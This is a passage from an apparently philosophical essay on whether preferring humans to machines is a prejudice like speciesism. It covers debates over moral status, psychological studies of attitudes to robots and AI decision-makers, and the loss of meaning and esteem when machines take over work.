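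Singer replied that punishment can be justified by its effects, such as deterring crime. Jaquet thinks this misses the point, which was about how much deserved suffering matters, not whether to punish. He adds that most people also favour the badly off over the comfortable, and their own children over strangers.

Kagan also suggests that a "mere prejudice" is a view someone holds on evidence she would not otherwise consider adequate. Singer called this a straw man, since his complaint was about unequal consideration, not evidence. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* notes that many philosophers find Kagan's argument unsatisfactory, and gives a different argument for his conclusion that one can be a speciesist without prejudice.

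Kagan suggests that most of us are not speciesists. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, describes a lecture in which he gave the example of Superman, who belongs to another species, though no one thinks he matters less for it. Kagan thinks we care about whether someone is a person, by which he means self-conscious and at least minimally rational. To cover human beings who have never been able to reason, he adds that someone who *could have been* a person also counts for more than an animal with similar abilities. He calls this view modal personism and does not claim to be confident of it.

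In *On ‘Modal Personism’*, McMahan finds Kagan's boundary arbitrary. Kagan's definition leaves out those who can still become persons, such as newborn babies, although a possibility that remains open seems to matter at least as much as one that has been lost. If the definition includes them, it may also include dogs. McMahan imagines a gene sequence that would make a dog's brain grow over several years until the dog became a person. If dogs were included, humans would lose the special status the view was meant to explain. McMahan still suspects that speciesism is mere prejudice. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* expresses doubt that anyone can support the view with more than brute intuition, and *Moral Status, Luck, and Modal Capacities* (2021) argues that even our intuitions favour humans over animals less than one might think.

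If Kagan is right, most people are not bigots, but anyone who accepts Superman as an equal has no obvious reason to reject a machine that is also a person. McMahan's example of the dog raises a further difficulty. Engineers might one day turn a simple program into a person through a similar series of upgrades, and it is unclear whether the program would count for more than a cat even before the upgrades.

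Jaquet rejects speciesism for a reason that fits machines better than Singer's does. He argues that being human is a merely biological property, like eye colour, and that such properties should not affect how much weight an interest gets. He recalls a story used by the philosopher James Rachels, in which children on Earth torment a teacher from Mars. The teacher is as intelligent and sensitive as any human and has the same cares, but his body is different. Jaquet thinks parents who favour their own children are no exception to this principle, because what matters is having raised and loved a child. Favouring a biological child over an adopted one merely because of the biological tie would be wrong.

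If Jaquet is right, a silicon body does not excuse mistreating a being with a mind like the teacher's. But the teacher complains that his pupils abuse him. He does not ask to rule their parents, and Jaquet's argument would not entitle him to do so.

### Does a prejudice need a victim?

The simplest reply to Page is that a prejudice has to be against someone. Singer says that kicking a stone along the road does nothing against its interests, because it has none, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being kicked, because it would suffer. If present machines also lack interests, then preferring human beings to them wrongs no machine and is not speciesism in Singer's sense. Page's accusation works only if his digital life-forms would have interests.

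This reply is good but incomplete, because a preference can harm others besides the beings it ranks lower. If human pride had led the translation bureau to keep its translators, its clients would have continued to get twice as many mistakes as necessary, perhaps including some in instructions for taking medicine. A hospital that rejected a better diagnostic program to protect its doctors' standing would be more to blame.

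A person can also be prejudiced, at least in Kagan's sense, without harming anybody. A listener might admire a piece of music until she learns that a program composed it, and then decide that it was always shallow. She has judged badly, even if she has wronged no one, because she is using a standard of evidence that she would not apply elsewhere.

The reply would lose much more of its force if some AI systems had moral status, meaning that their interests mattered for their own sake. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that artificial beings could exist who differ from us in no morally relevant respect, and that we would owe them similar consideration. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) report that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that AI systems will soon be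 sentient. The philosopher Jeff Sebo argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours for giving AI systems at least some moral consideration by 2030.

We might not know when we had created such a being. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma*, thinks it likely that we will build systems whose personhood is debatable, so that they might be persons or might fall far short. If we treat them as persons, we risk sacrificing real human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice. If we dismiss them as "only machines", we risk doing them grievous wrongs.

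The strength of the status objection depends on what the objector wants to do. Deleting a sentient program because it embarrasses us would be very hard to defend, but refusing to let it govern us is easier to defend, because moral status does not give anyone a right to rule. Singer stresses that equal consideration does not mean equal treatment. A small child's interests matter as much as an adult's, even though the child cannot vote. Schwitzgebel, replying to a reader who thought we should destroy any superior beings that threatened us, notes that you may defend yourself against a murderer who is chasing you, even though the murderer has full human standing.

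But if machines were persons who could take part in common decisions, permanently excluding them because they were not human would repeat what the count's ancestors did to the baker's ancestors. The objector could still ask that machines not rule over people, but she would have to give up any claim that people should rule over machines.

### When reason is the measure

Many people base human worth on reason, which is risky if machines may come to reason better than we do. Tomer Persico raises this problem for secular humanists in Persuasion's *What the Pope Is Telling Us*, which discusses *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical. He argues that if dignity rests on intelligence or rationality, a more intelligent system has the stronger claim to it. He therefore treats "speciesist" as an argument and not just an insult, but one that works only for people who already rank humans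 and machines on the same scale. His alternative is the belief that God created human beings in his own image, which gives them a worth they did not earn and cannot lose by being outperformed.

The argument from reason depends on the unstated premise that more reason means more worth. We do not believe this about one another. A brilliant logician has no greater right to a place in the lifeboat than her slower brother. Schwitzgebel observes in *Superhuman Moral Standing* that people who feel joy and misery more intensely do not get extra consideration for it, and neither do more productive workers or more creative playmates. He thinks it plausible that everyone above some good-enough level has full and equal standing, in which case a superhuman reasoner would have the same standing as we do.

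People's actual preference for humans also seems unlikely to depend on mental ability. Singer cites experiments by the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues in which participants chose between helping a human and helping a chimpanzee. Even when told that the chimpanzee had the more advanced mind, 66% chose the human. Most participants evidently did not base their choice on the capacity to reason, though this does not show that they were right to choose the human.

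Schwitzgebel does not think that a threshold settles the matter. He sees three ways in which a being might still come to have a higher moral standing than ours:

- It might have far more of something that already matters, such as rationality or the capacity for happiness. To outrank us despite equality among humans, it would need so much more that the difference became one of kind, or so much more that its interests outweighed ours in practice. Utilitarians reason in the second way when they put people before mice, although they count equal pleasures equally.
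- It might have some capacity that we cannot even conceive of, as a sea turtle cannot conceive of cryptocurrency. Someone who thinks only one thing matters, such as pleasure, can deny that an unknown capacity would raise anybody's standing. Someone who thinks several things matter has no clear reason to suppose that human beings have them all.
- It might be impossible to count. Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies and merge again. "One person, one point" gives no clear answer about how much such a being should count for.

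No one has shown that any machine will realise these possibilities, but they make it unwise to rest the status objection on the claim that nothing could ever matter more than a human being. The objector also cannot easily refuse to rank beings at all. Schwitzgebel imagines a runaway trolley with a frog on one track and a human being on the other, and he doubts that tossing a coin would be the most ethical response.

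Even so, a higher standing would settle less than the argument from reason suggests. It would matter most directly where interests compete, as in the trolley case, but it would not follow that the being with more at stake should decide what everyone else has to do.

### Three grounds for equal worth

If equal human worth does not depend on humans being the best reasoners, it needs some other basis. The candidates are reaching a threshold of ability, standing in certain relations to other people, and belonging to the human species.

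If everyone above a threshold of reasoning has the same full moral status, neither a genius nor a clever machine outranks an ordinary person. But any threshold high enough to exclude animals may also exclude some people with severe cognitive disabilities. Schwitzgebel says that these people have full status, either because they are above the threshold after all or on more complicated grounds, such as belonging to humanity. Another problem is that people chose the threshold, and a being with vastly greater powers might ask why it should be set just below us and not just below that being.

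On a relational account, people have moral status because of how they come to respect and value one another. This includes a man who cannot reason but whose family loves him. A machine's test scores are irrelevant, because moral status does not depend on ability. But *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) argues that social AI, such as companion robots, creates a problem for this approach too. People often make mistakes about whom they ought to value, and designers make these mistakes more likely by building social AI to evoke moral responses through imitating the traits and exchanges that matter between people. If a lonely man treats a chatbot as a friend, we need something other than the warmth of the relationship to judge whether the chatbot has moral status.

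The relational account is also weak in the case that matters most to the objector, where everyone has stopped respecting someone. That person needs a claim against the others, and it would be perverse if their contempt removed it. Supporters can answer that status depends on how people *ought* to relate to one another, but they then need a reason why people ought to relate that way, and that reason will provide most of the justification for the person's status.

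Species membership protects every human being, however disabled or unloved. It is the simplest of the three and the most open to the charge of prejudice, because it makes worth depend on what Jaquet calls a merely biological property. Some philosophers reply that being human is a social fact about belonging to the human community. Jaquet answers that some humans live in complete isolation, and that only the biological property belongs to all humans and to nobody else. People who believe that humans are made in the image of God have a further reason to draw the line at the species, but others have no cause to accept that reason.

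Species membership is easier to defend as one way of having full standing than as the only way. Every human being would then count fully, and so would a Martian teacher or a machine that met the threshold. This combination seems the best option for judging complaints about machines. It protects people whom a threshold alone might leave out, and it gives a superior reasoner equal standing without insulting it. It still favours a severely disabled human being over an equally capable pig, so it does not answer Singer's complaint on behalf of animals, but that complaint is separate from the question of whether a machine outranks us.

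### Three tests for a complaint

These arguments suggest three tests for a particular complaint, though none of the philosophers discussed here arranges them this way. Suppose a town has bought robots to build its houses and a program to help with planning, and a resident says, "We humans used to run this town, and now we come second to machines."

One test is to replace "humans" in the complaint with a once privileged group, as in "We noblemen used to run this town, and now we come second to shopkeepers" or "We men used to run this town, and now we come second to women." These speakers seem to think the town was theirs by right. Anyone who finds these versions absurd should be suspicious of the original and look for a relevant difference. But the swap gives only a warning. "We Basques used to run this town, and now we come second to officials from the capital" has the same form, yet many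 people who would laugh at the nobleman would want to know what the officials had done.

The next question is whether the resident objects to no longer being above others or to being below them. "Come second" could mean either. If the elected council still makes the decisions and the program merely forecasts traffic better than any councillor could, the residents have lost only their superiority, and the complaint is no better than the nobleman's. If the council has instead given the program authority to choose who gets the new houses, the program has a power over the residents that the shopkeepers never had over the noblemen. (Why being under such authority might be wrong, even when it is used well, depends on theories of social hierarchy.) The nobleman's words could also express either complaint. If the shopkeepers had taken away his vote, his complaint would deserve an answer, even if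 he had been arrogant before.

Another test is whom the preference for humans would wrong if people acted on it. The residents might take the housing decisions away from the program and give them to a committee. If the program has no interests, this does not wrong it. It may still wrong families who wait longer for a house because the committee is slower or plays favourites, so the residents owe those families a better reason than pride. If the program does have interests, the residents have to consider those too, and wiping its memory might be a serious wrong. But taking it off housing would not wrong it, just as voters do not wrong a mayor by choosing somebody else.

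## What psychology shows about where the worry comes from

The three tests sort the complaints people voice but don't explain why people make them. Psychologists can look for the causes by changing one detail of a story or picture and checking whether the unease changes too. If the worry is a prejudice (which wouldn't settle the moral charge of speciesism), we would expect people to react to details that don't affect anyone's standing, such as a robot's face. We would also expect them to hold machines to standards they don't apply to people, and to object even when a machine does as well as a person.

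### Robots that look too human

People often dislike it when another group becomes too similar to their own. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, thought this might explain the fear of lifelike robots. They compared a lifelike robot to an impostor, such as a meat-eater who claims to be vegetarian, because both blur a boundary that group members use to define themselves.

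In their first study, 182 Italians answered an online questionnaire after looking at photographs of one robot. Some saw a mechanical robot on wheels or legs, others a humanoid with a human shape but visible machinery, and others an android that copied a human body. They rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): the robot seems to lessen the value of human existence, it could damage relations between people, people could easily use it for evil, and it will soon control humans. The average rating was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. The gap between mechanical robots and androids is about three quarters of a standard deviation, a medium to large difference by the usual conventions.

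In the second study, 51 students at the University of Trento, 49 of them women, judged all three types. Their average damage ratings were 2.78, 3.08 and 4.16. Their average ratings of how far each type blurred the line between humans and machines rose more steeply, from 1.73 to 2.72 to 4.47. A statistical analysis suggested that the blurring accounted for part of the extra damage they expected from androids. Other psychologists have since replicated that link.

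In one respect this looks like prejudice. The participants were reacting to how the robots looked, since a photograph lowers nobody's standing and reveals little about what a robot can do. In the first study, crediting a robot with more of a mind did not explain why people expected more damage from it. But the worry was mild. On average, the first group disagreed with the statements even about androids, and the students' ratings were barely above 4, which means "neither agree nor disagree". Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge that the statements also mix status with safety and control, although they found a similar pattern for each statement. Photographs may also increase the worry. In an earlier study that they cite, 24 people met a lifelike android in person, and most of their comments included something positive.

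People also react to a robot's independence. *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) reports that autonomous robots threaten people's sense of human identity and uniqueness as well as their safety and resources. In later experiments, describing an AI as autonomous made it seem more threatening than describing it as sentient did. This reaction is easier to defend than a reaction to a face, since a machine that acts without orders may be harder to stop. But a machine can act autonomously without having authority over anyone, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it plans its own route.

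### Changing what counts as human

When the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people kept turning the conversation to what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they investigated this. Santoro and Monin listed ten attributes that people share with AI, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. About 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human.

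People who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than people who had read about trees did. In a further experiment, telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce this effect. Simmons reports the direction of the change but not its size.

Santoro and Monin had also expected people to play down the attributes that humans share with machines. That would have been a clear case of changing the standard once machines had met it, but participants went on rating logic and language as highly as before. They did rate the attributes that machines lack more highly, though this could also have an innocent explanation. People may value something more after noticing its absence, without being defensive.

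Even if the change is innocent, it is a poor basis for the objection, because if human standing depended on what machines cannot do, it would shrink with every advance. Santoro and Monin's participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the two psychologists ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened by them.

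Experiments on authorship test for a double standard more directly. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped write it. They thought such writing was less authentic, which helped explain the lower ratings. *When AI Does the Work* (2026) reports a study in which representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people saw the same public health slogans, attributed at random to an AI system or a human professional. Participants found the task less meaningful when they thought an AI had written the slogans.

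The quality of the slogans cannot explain this, because the wording was identical. Whether it shows prejudice depends on whether authorship matters. A letter of condolence loses something if the sender had a program write it, because the recipient wanted to know that someone had taken the trouble. A slogan about washing hands less clearly loses anything, but the participants still reported a loss of meaning. That loss belongs with lost purpose in the residue test and doesn't show that they felt lowered.

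### Losing a job to a robot or to a person

In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) varied whether a machine or a person replaced the worker in stories about job losses. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019), they ran 11 scenario studies and surveys with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America.

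In the basic scenario, a firm replaces its staff with either new employees or robots. *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of participants wanted the replacements to be human when they imagined this happening to others, but only 40% did when they imagined losing their own jobs. Participants felt that being replaced by a robot, rather than a person, threatened their self-worth less but their economic future more. The Technical University of Munich explains that people compare themselves less with machines than with other people, and adds that the same effects appeared among people who had recently lost their jobs.

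This is a problem for the view that machine work is especially degrading. Günther Anders believed that people feel ashamed when they measure themselves against machines, but these participants felt more belittled when another person took their place than when a robot did. If Ana, the translator, is like them, she would have felt worse being replaced by a more gifted human translator. The finding also doesn't fit a simple prejudice against machines, since someone who couldn't bear to rank below a robot would rather lose her job to a person. The participants did fear economic loss more when robots replaced them, but the residue test removes that loss.

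However, this finding may be going out of date. In 2019, few office workers had any reason to compare their prose or judgement with a machine's. Someone who now sees a chatbot draft her reports every day might start to make the comparison, and then losing her job to a robot would no longer seem better than losing it to a person. The preference for human replacements in other people's jobs is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect solidarity with workers as easily as bias against machines.

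Fear of automation can also turn people against other people. Esade's *The invisible shift* describes studies in which people who feared automation were more likely to support punitive immigration policies. In one, participants who imagined losing their job to a robot were more likely to decide that immigrant workers should lose their jobs first. The researchers attribute this to a zero-sum mindset, in which any gain for machines or outsiders must be a loss for locals. The reaction is ugly, but it doesn't show that the original fear was baseless, just as hostility to foreigners during a food shortage doesn't show that the shortage isn't real.

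### Machines that make moral decisions

Across six studies in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), people disliked the idea of machines making morally relevant decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. In two of these studies, the aversion persisted even when the decisions had good outcomes. Three more studies briefly examined ways to make such machines more acceptable, including limiting them to giving advice.

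The studies with good outcomes come close to meeting the residue test but fall short, because a machine can produce a good outcome without being accurate. We can learn that a drunk driver got home safely and still think he should not have driven, because we expect him to crash on another night. Participants may have thought of the machine in the same way.

They were also judging much weaker systems than today's, but people still attributed little mind to machines several years later. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 AI and non-AI entities. They placed the AI systems between inanimate objects and ants in their ability to plan and act, and rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. So the low view of machine minds that helped explain the aversion in Bigman and Gray's studies was still common after chatbots had become fluent.

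*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. People expected artificial moral advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones (roughly, more willing to harm one person to help several), and they distrusted advisers who reasoned that way. This distrust may be sensible, but it concerns the quality of the advice. Someone who would distrust a utilitarian human adviser just as much isn't objecting to a machine ranking above her.

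Complaints closer to a worry about status came up in a series of workshops. In late 2019, Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues invited 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States to five three-hour sessions, reported in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020). The participants discussed imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and helping the police. They had to choose between systems that differed mainly in accuracy and in whether they offered an explanation, an appeal or human oversight. The results are what participants said, so there is no effect size, and 60 people are too few to represent four countries.

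Participants sometimes described AI in general as cold. They complained more specifically that a credit-scoring system that gave no reasons was "too authoritarian". One German participant feared that if every employer used the same system, an applicant it rejected would never get a job. Others disliked the thought of being among the 5% of people a 95% accurate system gets wrong, with no way to show the mistake.

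But some of them accepted automatic decisions when the facts were plain. An American saw no need for an explanation if a camera caught a car running a red light, and a German was happy to do without a human judge for a parking fine. Another American, who doubted that she would understand an explanation of her credit score, preferred the most accurate system as long as she could appeal and discuss the result with someone. Fines and credit scores both affect what people must do or what they can get. The participants seem to have objected less to machines as such than to decisions that they could neither understand nor contest, and they would presumably dislike a human official who refused to give reasons or hear appeals. (Whether anyone has a right to a human decision is a separate matter.)

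### An experiment on authority and work

Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, suggest that people are angrier about machines that make decisions than about machines that do physical work. Programs that sentence criminals or select job applicants provoke this anger, but cruise control and mail sorters do not. Bridewell and colleagues think it is dehumanising for a machine to tell a person what she is worth. They also describe someone whose loan a computer refuses and whose loan officer then says there is nothing he can do.

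This fits the distinction between delegating authority and delegating productivity, but Bridewell and colleagues offer it as a conjecture, without data. The experiments above can't settle it either. Granulo and colleagues asked about jobs, Bigman and Gray asked about moral decisions, and neither compared machine work with machine authority at the same level of accuracy. Comparing their results would not help, because the studies used different stories and questions.

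A better experiment would describe a housing association with more applicants than flats. Someone has to assess the applications by checking incomes and measuring overcrowding, and someone has to decide who gets a flat. Each participant imagines applying and reads one of four versions:

| Who assesses the applications | Who decides | What the association has delegated to a machine |
|---|---|---|
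| A clerk | An officer | Nothing |
| A program | An officer | Productivity |
| A clerk | A program | Authority |
| A program | A program | Both |

In every version, an independent audit finds mistakes in 3% of cases, and applicants wait equally long, get the same explanation and have the same chance to appeal to an independent panel. Half the participants read that they got a flat, and the other half read that they didn't. All participants then rate statements about standing, such as "The association treated me as someone who counts", separately from statements about fairness and safety.

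The two middle rows matter most because in each, a machine does one job and a person does the other. If participants feel lower in status when the program decides than when it only assesses, they mind machine authority more than machine work. About 175 people in each of those versions would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The researchers should also ask participants how many mistakes they expect, since some will not believe the audit. If the difference disappears among those who believe it, participants were objecting to the program's expected mistakes.

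Some people would dislike the program only because its decision is final. A fifth version, in which the officer must strictly follow a points table, would help detect this. If participants resented him as much as the program, they would be objecting to rigid authority, whether human or machine.

### What the cause of a feeling can prove

Experiments like these can show what sets off the worry, how strong it is, and whether it depends on a false belief. They can't show whether lowering someone's standing is wrong. A critic may still hope to use the psychology indirectly by means of a debunking argument, which tries to show that a belief is unsupported because what causes it has no connection with whether it is true. Suppose someone believes that the number of stars is even because a coin came up heads. Once she learns where her belief came from, she should give it up, even though it might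 be true. Applied to the status objection, the argument runs:

1. People believe that machines degrade them because they feel that machines threaten their group.
2. They would feel this threat whether or not machines really degraded anyone.
3. If what causes a belief has no connection with its truth, the belief is unsupported unless there is some other reason for it.
4. Therefore the belief that machines degrade people is unsupported unless there is some other reason for it.

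The first premise is true of some people at most. It fits the students who looked at photographs of androids, although the evidence is only a statistical association. Ferrari and colleagues measured how far the robots seemed to blur the boundary between humans and machines, but did not vary this independently to test its effects. The premise fits badly with the workshops, where people complained that they could not appeal decisions.

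The second premise is weaker still, because a feeling of threat can be a response to a real loss. A woman whose colleagues have stopped inviting her to meetings may feel threatened because they are pushing her out. People sometimes feel threatened when they aren't losing anything, but the feeling can still be some evidence of a loss, just as a smoke detector that sometimes goes off for burnt toast can still be some evidence of fire.

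Feeling degraded is evidence of a real loss of status to the extent that the feeling is more common when the loss is real than when it isn't. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of people would feel degraded by an arrangement that really degraded them, and 60% by one that didn't. The feeling would then multiply the odds that the loss is real by 90/60, or 1.5, so someone who started with even odds should move to three to two. The debunking argument works only if the two percentages are equal, and no experiment described here shows that they are.

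Some evidence suggests that blurring the line between people and machines can do harm. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines show social and emotional abilities, people credit them with humanlike minds and then judge actual people to be less human. In one of the experiments, as described by the London School of Economics, participants who had seen robots display emotional behaviour, such as dancing, were more likely to support inhumane practices at work, including capsule dormitories and shakes in place of meals. If this is right, the fear that humanlike machines will lessen the value of human existence has some basis, although these experiments concerned the machines' apparent emotions and not their faces.

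The effect reversed in another experiment, where the robots had extreme abilities unlike human ones and participants saw real people as *more* human. So a machine that far surpasses us in unfamiliar ways may harm human standing less than a friendly one that resembles us. Someone who objects to every capable machine on the grounds that it demeans people would have to explain this result.

The argument ends with "unless there is some other reason for it", so it also allows that the objector may have one. A tenant may complain out of wounded pride and still be able to point to a program that decides where she lives. The debunking argument works only against someone whose sole reason is the feeling, such as someone who wants to ban androids because they give her the creeps. Critics of the objection have motives too. A company that sells decision-making software would like to believe that its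 products degrade no one, but this motive doesn't prove the company wrong.

### Why agreement is not enough

An objector who argues that the feeling must be right because so many people share it has a stronger case if those people judged independently. If each of 1,001 people has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is almost certain to be right. But if they all rely on the same misleading impression, a thousand opinions are hardly better evidence than one.

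Everyone who answers a survey about human status is human, so everyone has the same stake in the answer. A survey of French nobles in 1790 would probably have found that a large majority thought abolishing titles was degrading, but their agreement would have been weak evidence that it was, because they all had titles to lose. People may also share a factual mistake. If most participants in an experiment wrongly think that a program makes more errors than a judge, they may all object to it for that reason, without any concern about their status.

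Majority opinion can still matter to what a government should do. Suppose 80% of a town's residents don't want a computer program to allocate its housing. The council then has a good democratic reason not to use one, even if the residents are wrong to think it would degrade them.

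## Judging the objection when machines only do the work

A hypothetical town of 10,000 adults is fully automated, meaning that machines can do every economically useful task at least as well and as cheaply as people. Machines bake the bread, set broken bones and design the bridges. The residents still decide what the machines should do, through their council or in their own homes, and can change or stop the work whenever they like. Everyone has a comfortable income that no employer or official can withdraw. Since the residents have delegated all their productive work but kept full authority over it, any complaint about their standing has to come from the loss of work alone.

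### Worth that nobody earned

The machines do not seem to threaten the residents' inherent dignity. A newborn baby has never produced anything, yet has as much inherent dignity as a surgeon. Anyone who says the machines have reduced the residents' inherent dignity implies that productive people used to have more of it than unproductive people, which few objectors would accept.

People can lose social dignity, but they have often kept it without doing anything useful. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen described upper classes that avoided productive work because it marked low rank. Retired people mostly keep their neighbours' respect. The IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but human championships have continued, and grandmasters are still respected even though a phone can beat them.

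These examples refute the claim that people always lose standing when they stop producing or when a machine outdoes them, but they don't show that the town's residents will keep theirs. Veblen's gentlemen owned land and commanded servants, and their idleness showed off their wealth and power. Neighbours see retired people as having done their share, which a resident who has never worked couldn't claim. Spectators watch chess to see people compete and have no other use for the moves, whereas Ana's clients needed the translation itself.

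Catholic teaching gives equal worth a religious basis and still values work highly. The second chapter of Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) places the equal dignity of all human beings among the foundations of the Church's social teaching, and the encyclical turns to the dignity of work only in the fourth. Catholic Stand's opinion piece of the same title highlights paragraph 112, where Leo describes an "anti-human vision" that equates fullness with "having more". A town that measured its residents' worth by how much they produced would make a similar mistake.

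The fourth chapter covers the value of work, unemployment and an economy that values dignity. Catholic Stand complains that these categories date from 1891 and 1981, when the encyclicals *Rerum Novarum* and *Laborem Exercens* were issued. In the later one, John Paul II wrote that work has value mainly because a person does it, whatever the work is, and that people fulfil themselves by working. Both ideas could be true in the town. A resident without a job would keep all her worth but might lose one of the main ways of developing herself. The complaint is still partly justified, because teaching about fair wages gives little guidance where no employer needs workers.

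Leo discusses responsibility, transparency and the governance of AI in the third chapter. According to Catholic Stand, he admits in paragraph 98 that AI systems are "more 'cultivated' than 'built'" and that even their makers only partly understand them. This limited understanding is a good reason for people to keep making decisions themselves, as the residents do, but the reason would weaken if the makers came to understand their systems better.

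### Esteem for what people contribute

The objector can accept all this about worth and still say that the residents need something more from one another. The German philosopher Axel Honneth argued in *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992) that people need three kinds of recognition: love from those close to them, equal respect as holders of rights, and esteem for their particular contributions to shared goals. On his account, the older idea of honour combined respect and esteem, and modern societies separated them. Everybody now gets respect, but esteem has to be earned, and most adults earn it at work. The residents keep love and equal rights, but they lose the usual way of earning esteem.

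Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog, in *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), list four things that people get from work besides pay: excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition. People depend on work for these goods because most of them have to spend so much of their waking time there, though Gheaus and Herzog don't claim that it is the only possible source. The residents have plenty of time, so at least a shortage of hours wouldn't stop them from finding these goods elsewhere.

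John Rawls, the American political philosopher, thought self-respect was perhaps the most important good that a just society distributes. By self-respect he meant a secure sense that one's plans are worth carrying out, and confidence in one's ability to do so. A government cannot give people self-respect directly, but it can provide the "social bases" of self-respect, the conditions in which people usually develop it. Both sides can cite Rawls on what those conditions are. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) treats equal citizenship as the main one, and the residents have it. But in a later introduction to *Political Liberalism*, Rawls wrote that people who lack the opportunity for meaningful work lose self-respect and feel merely caught in their society.

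Studies of unemployment seem to support the objector. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had more time to read but borrowed fewer library books. They were also poor, however, so the study can't show how losing work affects people whose incomes are safe.

*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used German survey data that followed the same people over the years. Unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives than people in work, but their satisfaction rose substantially when they retired, even though they still had no job. Hetschko and colleagues suggest that this is because retired people no longer break a norm that adults should work. If they are right, some of the unhappiness of unemployment comes from failing to do what others expect, and that part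 would not arise in a town where nobody was expected to have a job.

### Danaher's case for welcoming the end of work

The philosopher John Danaher thinks people in the town's position would have good reason to celebrate. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) and an earlier article, he defines work as performing a skill for economic reward, and argues that nothing about work so defined makes it the only place to find excellence, contribution, community or status. People already find these in hobbies and voluntary activities, and would find them more often if they did not have to earn a living. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) distinguishes the claim that there are sources of meaning besides work from the claim that some of them are better because they lack work's bad features.

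Danaher calls those features structural, meaning they come from how modern economies organise work, not from a few bad employers. Most workers are part of a hierarchy and have little control over their day. For the status objection, this matters more than the question of meaning, because jobs lower people's standing as well as raising it. A cleaner gets little esteem from her job if the office staff never greet her, and the philosopher Richard Arneson has called some jobs "badges of failure". If a machine cleans the office and she keeps her pay, she no longer has to spend eight hours a day among people who ignore her.

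The economist Daniel Susskind adds that work means so much to people now mainly because they spend so much of their lives doing it. He compares work to a drug that gives a "pleasurable burst of purpose" and distracts them from looking for purpose elsewhere. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whom Scripter also quotes, jokes that if only jobs had value, we should smoke more and get fatter, because illness creates jobs.

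Danaher's case depends on the income being secure. A man who no longer has a boss but must please an official to keep his allowance still has a superior. Susskind reports a suspicion that a universal basic income would be "hush money". The town avoids this problem only because its residents control the machines and nobody can withdraw their incomes.

Danaher's own worry is that AI might cut people off from moral and intellectual life as well as from jobs. For example, an amateur astronomer may have time to search for comets every night, but a machine has probably already found them.

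### Meaning that people cannot simply replace

Scripter accepts Susskind's view that the link between work and meaning is contingent, so that people in a different society could live meaningfully without jobs. He denies that this helps people who lose their jobs in a society like ours. His reasons concern both the society and the person.

In present societies, jobs offer people things that hobbies do not. Tae Wan Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf, whom Scripter discusses, describe paid employment as a platform that lets people contribute through organisations and equipment they could not provide for themselves. A nurse, for example, can't run an intensive care ward in her spare time. People also see a job as a sign that someone is a respectable member of society. The sociologist Hartmut Rosa says that people who permanently lose their work come to see themselves as "freeloaders", because that is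 how people in their culture see them.

A person's own history also matters. Scripter calls a theory of meaning "thick" if it says that meaning comes from commitments and identities built up over time. An example is Bernard Williams's idea of a ground project, which is so central to someone's life that it gives him a reason to go on living. Suppose self-driving lorries replace truckers within a few years. A trucker who has made life on the road part of who he is cannot simply decide to care just as much about choral singing. Even if his town has an excellent choir, he may have neither the voice nor the interest, since thirty years of driving did not develop either.

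Scripter calls this the accessibility problem. He also coins "meaning whack" for the sudden loss of a source of meaning and "meaning wipe" for the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a trade. Either would be hard alone, but the two together would be harder. A trucker whose firm closes can apply to another firm unless the trade has gone too, and someone whose trade declines over forty years can at least see it coming. Harvey Lederman, another philosopher, argues that people could adjust over a lifetime to the washing machine, the dishwasher and the air conditioner, but that going through a century of such changes in five years would be different. He thinks it would be reasonable to grieve for lost work even if the world without it were better overall.

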